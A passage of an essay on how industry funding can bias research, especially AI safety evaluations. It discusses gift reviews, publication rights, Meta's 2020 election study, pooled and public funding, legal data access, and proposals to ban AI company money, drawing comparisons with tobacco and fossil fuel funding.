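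When authors have company ties, Bak-Coleman and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether the company saw the results before deciding to continue the study. A company that sees early results can quietly drop a project that is going badly. This check would take very little effort, and reviewers could make it without learning the authors' names.

Universities can act earlier by reviewing a gift before they accept it. The University of California still takes tobacco money, but each offer goes through a special review, according to Callender. A committee reviewing Company X's $100,000 gift could accept it on condition that someone other than Professor A leads any tests of X's models. This would extend management plans to gifts.

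Reviews delay the money and take up committee time, and the university has an interest in accepting it. Callender did not say how often the tobacco review leads to a refusal. In *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, Hiltner (2024) found little empirical research on how universities respond to industry influence, so it is hard to know whether such reviews work.

### The right to publish

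A research contract can guarantee that the researchers may publish whatever they find, which protects against a company that wants to suppress a bad result. An honest company gives up little by agreeing to this, apart from some control over its secrets. The public may still find it hard to check that researchers use this freedom. *Industry-funded research and publishing independence* (2015) points out that someone looking for a group's unfavourable findings might have to pay about $30 per article, and suggests publishing such findings where anyone can read them. Machine learning papers are usually free, so this is a smaller problem in AI.

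A right to publish does not help if the company has already shaped the study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election. The independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics chose their team, but only from people who had worked on an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

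The researchers had preregistered their studies, meaning they published their plans beforehand, and they cited this as proof that they had hidden no results. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. Reviewers did not know about these measures. The academics were free to publish and did so, but preregistration gave them no way to learn what Meta was changing on its platform.

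Some of the paper's other evidence of biased design is weaker. It contrasts an early Meta study of well-being, which used a lenient test of statistical significance, with the election research, which used a strict one. Under the lenient test, the finding that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump would have been significant. But researchers who test many outcomes should use a stricter standard, so this difference is not good evidence that anyone wanted to hide a harm.

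### Funding and computing that companies do not direct

Companies could also pay into a common fund and let independent scientists choose the projects. Researchers would then have less reason to please any one company. Tucker and colleagues recommended pooled donations for the UN's AI panel, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding for its evaluators.

Pooling alone is not enough, as the tobacco companies' joint research council showed. A useful pool needs rules that keep contributors and their lawyers out of funding decisions. Preferably, it also requires multi-year commitments, so that a company cannot leave after one embarrassing study. It should also name its contributors, so that readers can see which companies helped fund a grant.

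Government money avoids some of these difficulties, but there is much less of it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on grants for studying misinformation and disinformation during the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's budget presumably goes to building products, so the real gap in funding for research on social effects is smaller. Government funding also changes with politics, and recent US cuts have affected research on misinformation in particular.

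Public computing would work similarly. A government would pay for the computers, so researchers would no longer need donated hardware or cloud credit. This would help people who study models that anyone can download, but it would not give Professor A access to Company X's private model. There seems to be little evidence yet on whether pooled funds or public computing make AI research more independent.

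Researchers may need a law to get that kind of access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to give researchers access to some data, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it too early to judge the results. Voluntary access had worked badly. Researchers who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data, and published several papers before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. There was no sign that Meta had left them out on purpose.

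To protect privacy, researchers could analyse the data in a secure facility, as they do with US census records, and an independent board could decide who gets in. The paper also suggests making companies release internal research after a certain time, but warns that some companies might respond by doing less research.

Its last major proposal is an international panel on information technology, modelled on the one for climate change. The UN's panel on AI is already fairly close, and the dispute over its members' ties shows that such a panel needs good disclosure rules of its own. The paper discloses that Bak-Coleman has been a paid consultant to the UN.

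### Refusing the money

Some universities stopped taking tobacco money in the early 2000s, and some journals stopped reviewing tobacco-funded papers. Campaigners now want universities to treat oil companies the same way. Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter* calls on British and American universities to ban fossil fuel money for climate research. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam has announced a moratorium on new funding from organisations not aligned with the Paris climate agreement, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*, and Princeton has cut ties with parts of the fossil fuel industry.

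AI companies have started to face similar demands. The *Open Letter* (2025) mainly opposes the uncritical use of AI in education, but it also asks Dutch universities to reconsider any direct financial relationships with AI companies.

A ban stops all payments, including those offered on good terms. Many academics, along with the American Association of University Professors, opposed bans on tobacco industry funding. Their concern about academic freedom is stronger for AI, because the companies' products have many legitimate uses and people disagree about how harmful they are. A ban would also need a definition of "AI company." Google, for example, sells advertising and funds a great deal of computer science research unrelated to AI safety.

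The tobacco bans stopped some universities from taking the money, but their effect on research is less clear. By the time universities adopted them, scientists had known for decades that smoking causes cancer. Research on AI is at a much earlier stage, and some of it depends on the companies' cooperation. Professor A could give up the consulting work and sell the shares without affecting the safety test. But if Professor A refused free access to X's models, the $30,000 to pay for it would have to come from elsewhere, and X might still decline to sell it.
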